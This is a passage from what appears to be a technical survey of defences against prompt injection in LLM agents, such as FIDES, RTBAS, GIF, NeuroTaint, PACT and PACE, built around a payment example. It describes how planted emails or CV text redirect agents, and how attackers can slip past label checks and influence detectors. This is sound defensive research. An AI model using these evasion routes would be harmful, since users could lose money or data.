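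- In a scheduling agent, the quarantined model turns a correspondent's emails into a list of time slots, each from a fixed set.
- In a bug-fixing agent, it reduces a bug report to a category, the expected scope of the repair, and the files and line numbers that look suspicious.

The attack success rate fell to zero in all three cases. The shopping agent's two scores have 121 possible combinations, so each review can convey just under 7 bits. But an ordinary whole number has no fixed upper limit, so it can carry any amount of information. A long list of numbers could also encode text, so Jacob and colleagues have to cap the length of lists. If the stranger fooled the quarantined model into returning his account number, the type check would accept it, because an account number is also a whole number. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading values of this kind from their threat model.

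Short pieces of free text are riskier. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal to let a coding agent read method names of up to 30 characters from untrusted documentation. He doubts this is safe, because a method name within that limit can still read like an instruction. Thirty characters drawn from letters, digits and underscores can carry nearly 180 bits of information.

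*MAS-Guard* (2026) rebuilds a cautious version of FIDES to compare with its own defence of multi-agent systems. This version lets the planner read only yes-or-no answers and choices from a list, and stores anything longer out of sight until the final delivery.

### The FIDES experiment

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo alongside the basic loop, again with the 2024 models GPT-4o and o1. In each run, one model served as both planner and quarantined model. They compared four designs:

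- The basic planner reads every tool result.
- The variable-passing planner can pass hidden values to tools but has no way to read them and no quarantined model.
- FIDES can query a quarantined model and inspect variables.
- Tool Filter, an existing defence, asks the model at the start to discard any tools the task doesn't need.

The attacks were planted instructions that named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. Costa and colleagues ran the first three designs both with and without label checks. With GPT-4o, these are the numbers of successful injections once the misjudged cases are removed:

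| Planner | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variable-passing | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |
| Tool Filter | 20 | Not tested |

FIDES without checks did about as well as Tool Filter. Hiding the text prevented most attacks, but the planner could still inspect a variable and follow instructions in it. With checks, inspecting an untrusted variable made the context untrusted, and the program blocked the consequential actions that followed. The variable-passing planner needed no checks to stop these attacks because it could never read the attacker's text.

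The removed cases included attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful even though the program had blocked the call, and actions that the rules permitted, such as creating a calendar event with no guests. Another removed attack made the agent recommend a particular place to the user, but FIDES doesn't aim to prevent changes to the agent's answer.

The rules were also looser than the general rule for consequential actions. For payments, the program checked the label on the choice of tool but ignored the labels on the arguments. FIDES needs some leniency here because hidden variables exist to pass untrusted data to tools. But under this rule, the planner could ask the quarantined model for the account number in the plumber's emails, receive the stranger's number in a variable, and pay the stranger. The program would allow the payment, just as the Dual LLM pattern would send Bob's document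 to the wrong address. The zero in the table therefore shows that planted commands failed, but it provides little evidence about planted account numbers.

*SPIDES* (2026), which adapts the FIDES design to web-browsing agents, has a stricter rule for trusted actions. Neither the context nor the tool's input, including values passed through variables, may contain untrusted information. That rule would stop both the payment to the stranger and the genuine one. Kolluri and colleagues define the rule so that a developer can choose which arguments need to be trusted, which suits the plumber's case better.

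### What the checks cost

These are the percentages of user tasks that each planner completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Basic, no checks (GPT-4o) | Basic, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (GPT-4o) | Basic, checks (o1) | FIDES, checks (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
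| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner in the workspace, banking and Slack settings. Averaged over all four settings, the gain was 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. FIDES with checks still completed far fewer tasks than the basic planner without them. With o1, the averages were about 61 per cent and 84 per cent respectively.

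Travel was the exception. The checks barely hindered the basic planner there, since many of the tools may run in an untrusted context, but FIDES still had to work through variables. Costa and colleagues classify 90 per cent of the travel tasks as data-independent but needing a quarantined model, which GPT-4o used inconsistently. Across the benchmark, GPT-4o also mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls. With o1, the travel gap between FIDES and the basic planner shrank from 32 points to 7.

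This suggests that a better planner would help more in some settings than in others. Costa and colleagues classify 95 per cent of workspace tasks as data-independent, compared with 90 per cent in travel, 56 per cent in banking and 57 per cent in Slack. FIDES with o1 already completed close to those shares of tasks in banking and Slack, so a stronger model could gain little there under the same rules. In workspace and travel it was 20 to 30 percentage points below them. A planner can exceed these shares because it sometimes completes a data-dependent task by luck. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see the amounts but not the descriptions, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password.

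Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the experiment because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The experiment therefore tested hidden variables and the quarantined model, but not typed answers as endorsement. A version that let typed answers through could complete more of the data-dependent tasks, but it would also allow some influence from outsiders. FIDES also makes extra model calls, which add delay and expense, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to reduce them.

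### Later tests of hidden variables

Kolluri and colleagues reran FIDES on AgentDojo with o3-mini and o4-mini, OpenAI models from 2025, under the same security rules. With o3-mini, FIDES completed 50.1 per cent of tasks without human approval, and the basic planner with label checks completed 35.5 per cent. This advantage of about 15 points is close to the one Costa and colleagues found with o1.

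Kolluri and colleagues also built an improved planner, Prudentia, which completed 59.1 per cent. The FIDES planner isn't given the rules it has to satisfy, so it sometimes inspects a variable unnecessarily and loses permission for the action it needs next. Prudentia's planner is given the rule for each tool and the label on its own context. Before it inspects a variable, it has to explain why and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data. The program still enforces the rules, so a bad plan can make a task fail but can't authorise a forbidden action. On data-independent tasks, Prudentia's completion rate without human approval was up to 25 per cent higher than that of FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues report that Prudentia did especially well with GPT-5.

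Agents seem to complete far fewer tasks when labels are used without hidden variables. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied the FIDES label rules to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, together with one of the benchmark's built-in defences. The agent completed 33.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 83.7 per cent with the built-in defence alone. The set-up differs from Costa and colleagues', but the result is closer to their basic planner with checks than to FIDES.

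On a second benchmark, WASP, isolation made the agent more useful as well as safer. WASP simulates GitLab and Reddit, where an attacker can plant text in an issue or a post. Kolluri and colleagues replaced everything users had written with variables and left the sites' own buttons and text boxes visible. Across four models, attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every setting, and with o1 on GitLab it completed 85.4 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent for the basic agent. Planted instructions often confused the basic agent, but Prudentia's planner never saw them. The benchmark suits this design unusually well, because its only user tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to read what anyone has written.

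## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

Hiding untrusted text works best when the planner doesn't need to read it. A less drastic approach lets the model read everything, estimates which inputs influenced its output, and drops the labels of the rest. If the newsletter had no effect on the plumber's payment, the payment doesn't need to carry the newsletter's label, so over-tainting no longer blocks it.

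Some inputs have no effect on the output. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,083 values that programs had put into prompts, each paired with the resulting output. The output might copy the value word for word, reword it, summarise it, reduce it to a yes or a score, or show no trace of it. Influence is hard to estimate when the output is a bare yes, because the input decides the output without leaving any words in it. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that 12 to 14 per cent of such values never reached the output. Those prompts came from ordinary programs, and an agent's long conversation probably contains more irrelevant material.

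### Regenerating the answer from fewer inputs

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, describes permissive propagation, which keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. Let y be the model's answer from all its inputs, and y_S its answer from a subset S. The method looks for a small S for which y_S is close enough to y, then uses y_S instead of y and gives it the join of the labels in S. This assumes that the model answers much the same way without the irrelevant inputs, and that software can tell when two answers are similar.

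Siddiqui and colleagues built one version that puts retrieved documents in the prompt and another that uses a k-nearest-neighbours language model, which also looks up similar stored passages as it predicts each token. In tests with an agent, their method improved on a baseline in more than 85 per cent of cases. The baseline, which asked the model to predict the label of its own output, is weak, and beating it does not show how often the new labels were right.

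Searching for the subset is expensive, since n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, calculate that even the optimised search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. Their own system replaces the search with one screening step:

1. A screener marks the parts of the conversation that the next action depends on.
2. The program joins the labels of those parts into a single label ℓ.
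3. It replaces every message whose label may not flow to ℓ with a blank marker.
4. The model writes its tool call from the redacted conversation.
5. If ℓ breaks the rule for that tool, the program asks the user before running the call.
6. The tool's result takes the join of ℓ and the tool's own label.

The screener can be a second language model that reads the whole conversation, or a small neural network that works from attention scores. The network needs a draft of the next message to analyse, so the agent's model has to run twice. In either case, the developer supplies the original labels and the rules.

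This works well for the newsletter. The screener marks the address-book entry and the user's request to pay the plumber 240 euros, the program blanks out the newsletter, and the model requests the payment using only trusted text. It helps less with the invoice. If the screener keeps the invoice, ℓ is untrusted and the program has to ask the user. If the screener drops it, the model no longer has the amount and may guess one, which would count as trusted.

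Zhong and colleagues tested both screeners on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and set the program to skip any call that needed the user's approval. No attack that broke the rules succeeded. The rules did not cover one workspace injection, because it was in text labelled as the user's own. Without attacks, utility fell by 10 per cent with the language-model screener and 7.4 per cent with the attention screener. In Slack, where many tasks require the agent to act on untrusted web pages, the two versions completed 22 and 33 per cent of tasks. Cost and running time roughly doubled in the banking setting. The attention screener was trained on 40 AgentDojo cases, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

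Mistakes by the screener tended to spoil tasks without exposing data. In a separate test of 37 tasks involving private data, the language-model version asked for unnecessary confirmation in three. In four others, it should have asked but went ahead with the private data blanked out. The paper appears to have swapped its definitions of these two error rates, since its results make sense only this way round. Asking before every call would have been unnecessary in 11 of the 37 tasks.

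### How dropped inputs can still affect the action

Zhong and colleagues claim that the screener's mistakes can't compromise security, because the program removes any text whose label the screener drops. They are right about what the model can copy or obey. If the screener wrongly ignores the stranger's email, the program removes it, and the new payment request can't contain his account number.

But the program chose what to keep after something had read the full conversation, including the text it later removed. Suppose the user says, "Pay the plumber 240 euros unless he has emailed to cancel the job", and the plumber has cancelled. The stranger may want to cause trouble by getting the payment made anyway, so he emails to say that the job is back on. Under permissive propagation, the outcome could change like this:

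| Emails in the mailbox | Answer from all inputs | Answer from trusted inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber's cancellation | Don't pay | Pay | The answers differ, so the emails stay and no payment happens |
| Cancellation and stranger's email | Pay | Pay | The answers match, so the program drops the emails and allows the payment |

The third column assumes that an agent that sees no emails concludes that nobody has cancelled. In the second row, the payment's label is accurate in a narrow sense, because the model wrote the final request from trusted text alone, but the stranger still decided whether the payment happened.

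RTBAS has a similar leak. It keeps or removes messages by label, so the screener affects the next step only through its choice of ℓ. With four possible labels, that choice carries at most two bits. The bits can add up over a run, because a tool result stays visible in later trusted steps only if it was fetched under a trusted label. Fenton's program leaked a secret in much the same way, by skipping an assignment.

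This leak gives an attacker far less power than control of the account number would. A developer could close it by giving the screener only trusted text and the names of the other inputs. The screener would then have to estimate whether an email mattered without access to its text, and the design would be close to FIDES.

The program also has to give the model the redacted conversation every time. In the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues print, the program redacts the conversation before the agent replies to the user, but then gives the model the unredacted version. This is presumably a misprint. If a developer followed it literally, the reply's label would not reflect some of the text the model had read.

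### Measuring influence with the Jacobian

Geometric Information Flow (GIF; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures what influenced the model's answer without changing the answer. It defines the influence of a piece of text by how visible a small change to that text would be in the output. Let x be the embeddings of the tokens in the stranger's email. If we add random noise U, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ, to x, and let Y be the next token the model produces, the flow is the mutual information I(U; Y). This measures how much an observer learns about the noise by seeing Y, and it is zero if the noise has no effect on Y.

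Calculating this exactly would mean averaging the model's output over all possible noise. Štorek and colleagues approximate it near the actual input, using four quantities:

- J, the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each number in the model's final hidden state changes with each number in x.
- W is the matrix that turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.
- p is the list of probabilities that the model computes from those scores.
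- F = diag(p) − ppᵀ describes how sensitive the probabilities are to the scores.

They combine these into M = JᵀWᵀFWJ, which is large in directions where a small change to the email moves the probabilities a lot. The estimate is

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM).

Their main theorem assumes that the hidden state changes smoothly near x, and concludes that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. They call this property local soundness. They checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and note that this does not verify any deployed model.

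In a worked example of GIF, a job applicant plants an instruction in a CV, and a hiring agent obeys it. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text. In tests with six open models on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, GIF's reported recall was near-perfect, meaning that it flagged almost every real flow.

GIF also flags flows that don't matter, so Štorek and colleagues add a language model to review the flagged flows. With GIF's output, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched or beat GPT-5.5 working alone, at less than an eightieth of the cost. GIF is therefore a good way to find text worth reviewing, but dropping a label then depends on a language model's judgement.

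### How far a local bound supports a guarantee

An attacker writes different words, which can move the embeddings much further than slight noise would, and the theorem doesn't bound the error for changes that large.

Xu and colleagues prove that the local measure can be almost zero for an input that decides the output. In their example, a model chooses between two tokens with scores βu and 0, where u is the input. With β = 20 and u = 1, the first token is almost certain, and the gradient of its probability with respect to u is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸. But changing u to −1 reverses the choice.

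The measure is weakest when the model is confident. With two possible tokens, the entries of F have size p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.0001 when one has a probability of 0.9999. A model that copies the stranger's account number is likely to be confident about every digit. Small changes to the embeddings would then hardly affect the payment, even though a different number in the email would send the money to a different account.

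Xu and colleagues also found this weakness in tests comparing GIF with their own tool, Sightline, which learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that a model used an input. They measured how often each method ranked a real flow above a non-flow; guessing would score 50 per cent. On the fifth of outputs where the models were most confident, Sightline scored between 90.9 and 96.0 per cent on four open models. GIF scored between 62.5 and 75.3 per cent, even when adapted to cover 32 output tokens. Xu and colleagues implemented GIF themselves, which could have disadvantaged it, but its loss of signal also follows from the formula for F.

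A guarantee would need a bound that covers every text an attacker could write, not only small changes to the text they did write. In the newsletter example, this would mean that no newsletter could change the payment, and the success of prompt injection is good evidence that such a bound doesn't hold. GIF's bound is therefore evidence about one text in one context, and a low score gives no assurance that the newsletter didn't affect the payment.

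### Auditing a finished run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the agent has finished. The developer lists the tools that return untrusted data and the tools whose calls need auditing, and NeuroTaint searches the log for three kinds of connection between them.

NeuroTaint uses a graph to record how text moves between the agent's steps. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the text's taint label with it and restores the label when a later session retrieves the text. It can therefore trace a report written on Thursday to a document the agent stored on Monday.

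To detect copied content, the method searches the arguments of each audited call for text from each source. It looks first for exact markers and shared wording, then for similar meaning. It compares long pages piece by piece so that harmless text doesn't mask a short planted passage.

**Causal influence.** If the system finds no copied content in a tool call, it prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call had the source returned something neutral. This can detect influence that leaves no text in the call, such as a search result that changes which tool the agent chooses. But the prediction isn't checked by rerunning the agent with neutral content, and the confidence estimate comes from the same model.

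The causal test replaces one source at a time, so it can miss the influence of sources that duplicate each other. If two emails each tell the agent that the plumber's job is back on, replacing one leaves the other in place. The model could correctly answer that the agent would have paid anyway, and NeuroTaint would then mark neither email as an influence. Xu and colleagues measured this effect with a method that deletes one input at a time. Its score fell from 92.9–96.6 per cent to 54.0–68.8 per cent after they added two more copies of the same content.

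### F1 and the cost of a missed flow

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted data is supposed to influence an audited call. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, using GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. The last row below shows calculated results for a detector that flags every scenario.

| Method | Flows caught | Flows missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
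|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 108 | 92 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Flag everything | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real flows that the method catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts flows caught, FP false alarms and FN flows missed. A missed flow and a false alarm therefore lower the score equally. In a system that blocks payments, a false alarm may cost the user one click, while a missed flow may send her money to a stranger.

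NeuroTaint misses 6.5 per cent of flows and raises false alarms on 8 per cent of harmless scenarios. On TaintBench, where half the scenarios contain a flow, flagging everything would do less harm than using NeuroTaint if a missed flow were more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one call in a thousand involved such a flow, that threshold would rise to about 14,000 times. An auditor with this error rate could therefore suit a busy system with low stakes but be a poor way to authorise bank transfers. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses were flows that it could trace only by meaning, mostly after repeated rewording, which an attacker can try to cause.

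The comparison with FIDES is not a fair test of an enforcer. FIDES checks whether untrusted data could have influenced a call, while TaintBench scores it on whether the scenario was designed so that the data would. A conservative system is expected to raise false alarms under that scoring. The false alarms measure a real drawback, though the share of tasks completed would measure it better.

The 92 missed flows are harder to explain, because a system that labels everything after an untrusted read as untrusted should miss none if its source labels are right. The baseline instead looks for known paths between tools. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses. It also loses its labels when a session ends, whereas Costa and colleagues' rules label stored data. Because the score of 0.522 measures this baseline, which did worse than flagging everything,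 it is poor evidence about FIDES itself.

The methods scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, with F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 for both on a selection of injection cases from ToolEmu. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than data flow, so they are a weaker test of what NeuroTaint is for.

TaintBench counts a scenario as containing a flow even if the agent resists the attack during the run, so some of its labels are wrong. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, probably in large part because there was often no flow to find.

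### Whether a check on an estimated label is enforcement

The effect of a wrong estimate depends on what the program does with it. If the program removes the text estimated to be irrelevant and has the model generate the action again, the label records what the model read when it wrote the new action. The program knows this exactly because it assembled the text, so the check still enforces a rule about what the model was allowed to read. A wrong estimate can remove something useful or leak a little information through the choice of inputs, but it can't put the stranger's account number into a payment labelled as trusted.

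If the program keeps the original answer and only removes labels, any influence that the estimate missed is still in the action. If it missed the influence of the stranger's message, the stranger's account number would stay in the payment request with a trusted label, and an exact check would let it through. The program can therefore block only the influence that the estimator detects, and the estimator's miss rate is the labelling error e₁ from the earlier bound on forbidden payments. GIF and NeuroTaint both have this limit if a developer uses their results to clear an action.

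Sightline aims to limit the miss rate by setting its threshold from n groups of labelled examples. It draws one real flow from each group, scores it, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ and α is the highest acceptable miss rate. With 1,000 groups and α = 1 per cent, k is 10. If a new group is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the statistics, the chance of missing a real flow from the new group is at most α.

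An attacker can break that condition by writing his email after the developer has set the threshold and looking for wording that scores below it. The limit holds in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to cause a miss. In an AgentDojo test with α set at 5 per cent, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. An integrity rule using the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attack calls, but none of those attacks was designed to defeat Sightline.

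Such an estimator could be more useful as the screener in a system like RTBAS. If it missed a source's influence, the program would remove that source's text and generate the action again, so the likely result would be a failed task instead of a payment to the stranger. This requires running the model a second time, and the plumber's payment would still carry the invoice's label.

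## Checking where each argument of an action came from

The invoice's label blocks the plumber's payment only because the rule treats the payment as a single item. An email may supply the amount but not the account. If the program joins the labels of the two arguments, the genuine payment gets the same label as a payment to the stranger:

| Payment | Source of the account | Source of the amount | Label for the whole call |
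|---|---|---|---|
| To the plumber | Address book | Email | Untrusted |
| To the stranger | Email | Email | Untrusted |

A monitor that uses only the last column has to allow both payments or block both. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, using the recipient and body of an email instead of an account and an amount. Their remedy is to check each argument separately.

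CaMeL's interpreter tags every value, so a rule can already require that an account come from the address book, and FIDES gives each hidden variable its own label. Fan and colleagues are therefore not quite fair when they say that both systems decide at the level of the whole call. Their own system, PACT, adds a general policy for which kinds of argument need which kinds of source, so a developer doesn't have to invent a rule for every tool.

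### PACT's tags and checks

PACT attaches a tag to every value v:

π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩.

O(v) is the set of sources that contributed to the value v, and τ(v) is the value's trust level. The four trust levels, from highest to lowest, cover constants set by the trusted software, the user's own input, tool output and external content. B(v) is the set of unresolved obligations, which are conditions someone still has to meet, such as confirmation by the user.

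When the agent combines two values, the program merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all their sources and obligations and takes the lower of their trust levels. If an emailed invoice is for 240 euros and the user asks the agent to add a 10-euro tip, the 250-euro total has both the user and the email as sources, but its trust level is external, like the email's.

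Each tool has a contract that gives every argument a role. A "target" is a destination, such as a recipient, a web address or an account, and "content" is text or data that the call carries. The other roles are for commands, credentials, the selection of an object, and settings that change how a tool behaves. For each argument i, the contract states a minimum trust level τᵢ, a set of forbidden sources Fᵢ and a set of required obligations Rᵢ. Before the call runs, the program makes three checks on each value vᵢ:

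1. Its trust is high enough: τ(vᵢ) ≥ τᵢ.
2. None of its sources is forbidden: O(vᵢ) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅.
3. Someone has met every obligation in B(vᵢ) ∪ Rᵢ.

The second check is needed because a tool can raise a value's trust level. If the agent puts a web page through a summarising tool, the summary can be returned as tool output, which is trusted one level more than the page. The page remains in the summary's set of sources, so the program can still reject the summary. When Fan and colleagues stopped tracking sources from one step to the next, PACT's security score in a controlled test fell from 100 to 80 per cent.

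For `send_payment`, a suitable contract would give these results:

| Argument and value | Contract | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account: the plumber's | Target; at least user trust; no email among the sources | Address book; user trust | Passes |
| Amount: 240 euros | Content; any trust level | Email; external trust | Passes |
| Account: the stranger's | Target; at least user trust; no email among the sources | Email; external trust | Program blocks the call |

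The developer has to make two decisions to get this table. The first is to declare that the address book holds the user's own entries. By default, PACT gives the result of a structured internal tool the "tool output" level, which is too low for a target, so the program would block the genuine account as well. The second is which role to give the amount, because PACT's standard list has no role for amounts. Treating the amount as content lets the invoice supply it, while a stricter choice would block the payment.

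To deal with the forged invoice for 2,400 euros, the contract could include an obligation for the user to confirm any amount that came from an email. Her confirmation produces a certificate that records the obligation she met and the roles it applies to. The email remains among the value's sources, and the agent can't reuse the certificate for an argument with a different role. This confirmation is a form of endorsement limited to one argument.

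### What remains with perfect provenance

Fan and colleagues first tested these checks by giving the program the true source of every value. PACT made no mistakes on nine legitimate calls and eight malicious ones, on 50 further scenarios, on 30 attacks written after the contracts were final, or on 75 longer runs of up to 20 steps. Less detailed contracts were just as secure but blocked many legitimate tasks. A contract that demanded the highest trust for every argument allowed 8.3 per cent of them, and one with a single threshold for all of a tool's arguments allowed 58.3 per cent.

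When the true sources are given, the contract almost directly determines the outcome, so a perfect score mainly shows that the contracts can express the right distinction. In the same test, a version of CaMeL blocked six of the nine legitimate calls. A version of FIDES blocked three of the legitimate calls and missed five of the eight attacks. Fan and colleagues wrote simplified versions of both systems for this comparison, so these results are a poor guide to how the originals would perform.

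Even perfect provenance doesn't stop an attack that uses only permitted sources, such as the forged invoice. PACT also doesn't cover attacks on the choice of tool. An email could lead the agent to pay the plumber twice, or to pay him when the user had asked only for a summary of her mail. The account would come from the address book and the amount from a genuine invoice, so every argument would pass the check.

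This gap exists because PACT has no equivalent of ℓ_f, the label Costa and colleagues put on the choice of tool. Their AgentDojo experiment had the opposite gap for payments, since it checked the choice of tool but not the arguments. A developer can require both checks, but then the planner's context has to stay trusted until the payment, which brings back hidden variables and their drawbacks.

### PACT with inferred provenance

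In a real agent, nobody supplies the true sources. For AgentDojo, PACT inferred the role of each argument from the tool's name, parameters and description. It inferred sources by comparing values with earlier text, and used a language model for unclear cases. These are the percentages of user tasks completed, with the number of attacks that succeeded when there was no defence:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT | Successful attacks, no defence |
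|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 2 of 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8 | 29.9 | 45.4 | 3 of 27 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 29.9 | 38.1 | 1 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 1 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 30.9 | 46.4 | 3 of 27 |

PACT completed 7 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL on every model, which is good evidence that checking arguments separately blocks fewer legitimate tasks. The evidence on security is much weaker. Fan and colleagues report 100 per cent security on the last three models, but two of those had resisted 26 of the 27 attacks without any defence. For the first two models, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether one attack or none got past PACT.

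PACT's inference was often wrong. On 20 real tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, it assigned the right role 87.1 per cent of the time and the right source 77.4 per cent. This gives error rates of 12.9 per cent for the rule and 22.6 per cent for the label in the earlier bound on forbidden payments. Adding them overstates the danger, because many of the mistakes block a legitimate call instead of allowing a bad one.

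Systematic errors in assigning roles do more damage than random ones. With half of all roles assigned at random, PACT, backed by some extra policies, still blocked 88 per cent of attacks. When Fan and colleagues relabelled every target as content, PACT blocked only 40 per cent. An attacker who can write a tool's description might be able to cause systematic errors, since PACT uses the description to assign roles.

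Careful contracts may not take long to set up. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, set-up took 75 minutes, and PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. With only 13 attacks, though, the true miss rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

### Rules over the history of a run

Some restrictions depend on earlier events as well as on the source of a value. For example, a developer might want to block outgoing email once an agent has read both a stranger's document and a secret file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, which records events in a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with an edge to any later event it may have influenced.

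FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a database query language in which a rule can refer to itself. One rule, paraphrased, blocks an action that sends secret data to an outsider if untrusted input has influenced the action. Two further rules define influence. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event. The second rule applies to its own results, so it follows a chain of dependencies of any length. Datalog evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts and gives a single answer, so FORGE can evaluate the policy before every action.

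The graph alone doesn't separate the arguments of a call. FORGE assumes that each message from the model depends on every message in its history, so once the agent has read the invoice, the whole payment request is tainted, as in the basic agent loop. The graph is more precise when several agents work at once, because reading an email taints only the agent that read it and any agents that receive something derived from it.

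A FORGE rule can treat the account and the amount differently only by checking the values in the call. FORGE's rules for an online shop similarly track the payment method originally used for each order. A rule for the plumber could allow a payment only to an account that the address book returned.

The developer still has to decide which influences are acceptable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agents' actions, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. In the plumber's case, the graph would connect both the invoice and the stranger's email to the payment, and only the policy can treat them differently.

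As with any reference monitor, FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through it. The recorded facts must also be accurate and complete. A missing edge in the graph can hide an attack, while extra edges only cause unnecessary blocking. FORGE can use a language model to translate a policy from ordinary English, which carries the same risk as Progent's model-written policies.

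Adding FORGE's own provenance policy to a prompt that repeats the user's request cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. Without attacks, the agent completed 62.5 per cent of tasks, almost twice as many as with the FIDES label rules but 21 percentage points fewer than with the prompt alone. The policy added about 6 per cent to the typical running time.

On a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline, FORGE raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, averaged over three models. Breaking the airline's rules can make a task on this benchmark fail, and when FORGE blocks an action it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct itself. This doesn't help with the plumber's invoice, because retrying can't make the amount come from a trusted source.

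### Authority from the user's request

The address-book check establishes that an account is genuine, but not that the user wanted to pay it. PACE, a design from October 2026, adds a check against the user's request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe how it handles each proposed call:

1. The program freezes the call, so its arguments can't change during the checks.
2. It adds the call to a graph of the run, with an edge from each argument to the call and another from the call to its effect.
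3. A path check looks for routes from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect, and finds the cheapest set of edges that would cut them all.
4. An effect check compares what the call would do with the authority that the user's request gives the agent.

The program derives that authority from the request alone, before any email can influence it. The authority can limit an action's purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and how long the permission lasts. Nothing the model writes can extend it. If the user asks the agent to pay the plumber up to 300 euros, the effect check can stop a payment of 2,400 euros even if the invoice looks perfect. But "pay this month's plumbing invoice" names neither an account nor an amount, so a limit derived from those words must either be loose or block the payment.

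The path check can cut only edges that belong to the current call, because the agent can't undo what it has already read. Li and colleagues prove that the program can therefore separate the untrusted data from the effect only by blocking the call or by removing every argument that has a recorded path from untrusted or protected data. In the plumber's case, the amount has such a path, and a payment without an amount is useless. Li and colleagues find that removing an argument is rarely a valid cut when the model chose the call, so the program will usually have to block it.

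### The certified and tested versions of PACE

Li and colleagues define a certified version of PACE that satisfies their guarantees, but all their experiments use a version with looser rules. The tested version can run a call that the path check blocks if the effect check approves it. It can also repair a call without checking the repaired call again, and release calls labelled as reversible and internal even if they exceed the user's authority or budget.

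In the certified version, a recorded path from untrusted data to an unsafe effect can't complete, provided the graph and its labels are accurate and the program carries out each cut. The tested version has this property only for calls where its final action preserves the cut. Its narrower guarantee is that an unauthorised action that is irreversible or reaches an outsider can run only through a declared repair. This guarantee depends on a correct reading of the user's request and of each tool's effects.

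Li and colleagues measured the separate contribution of each check on part of the benchmarks, using Qwen-3.8-27B. The figures are percentages:

| Version | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 |
| Path check alone | 0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect check alone | 0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
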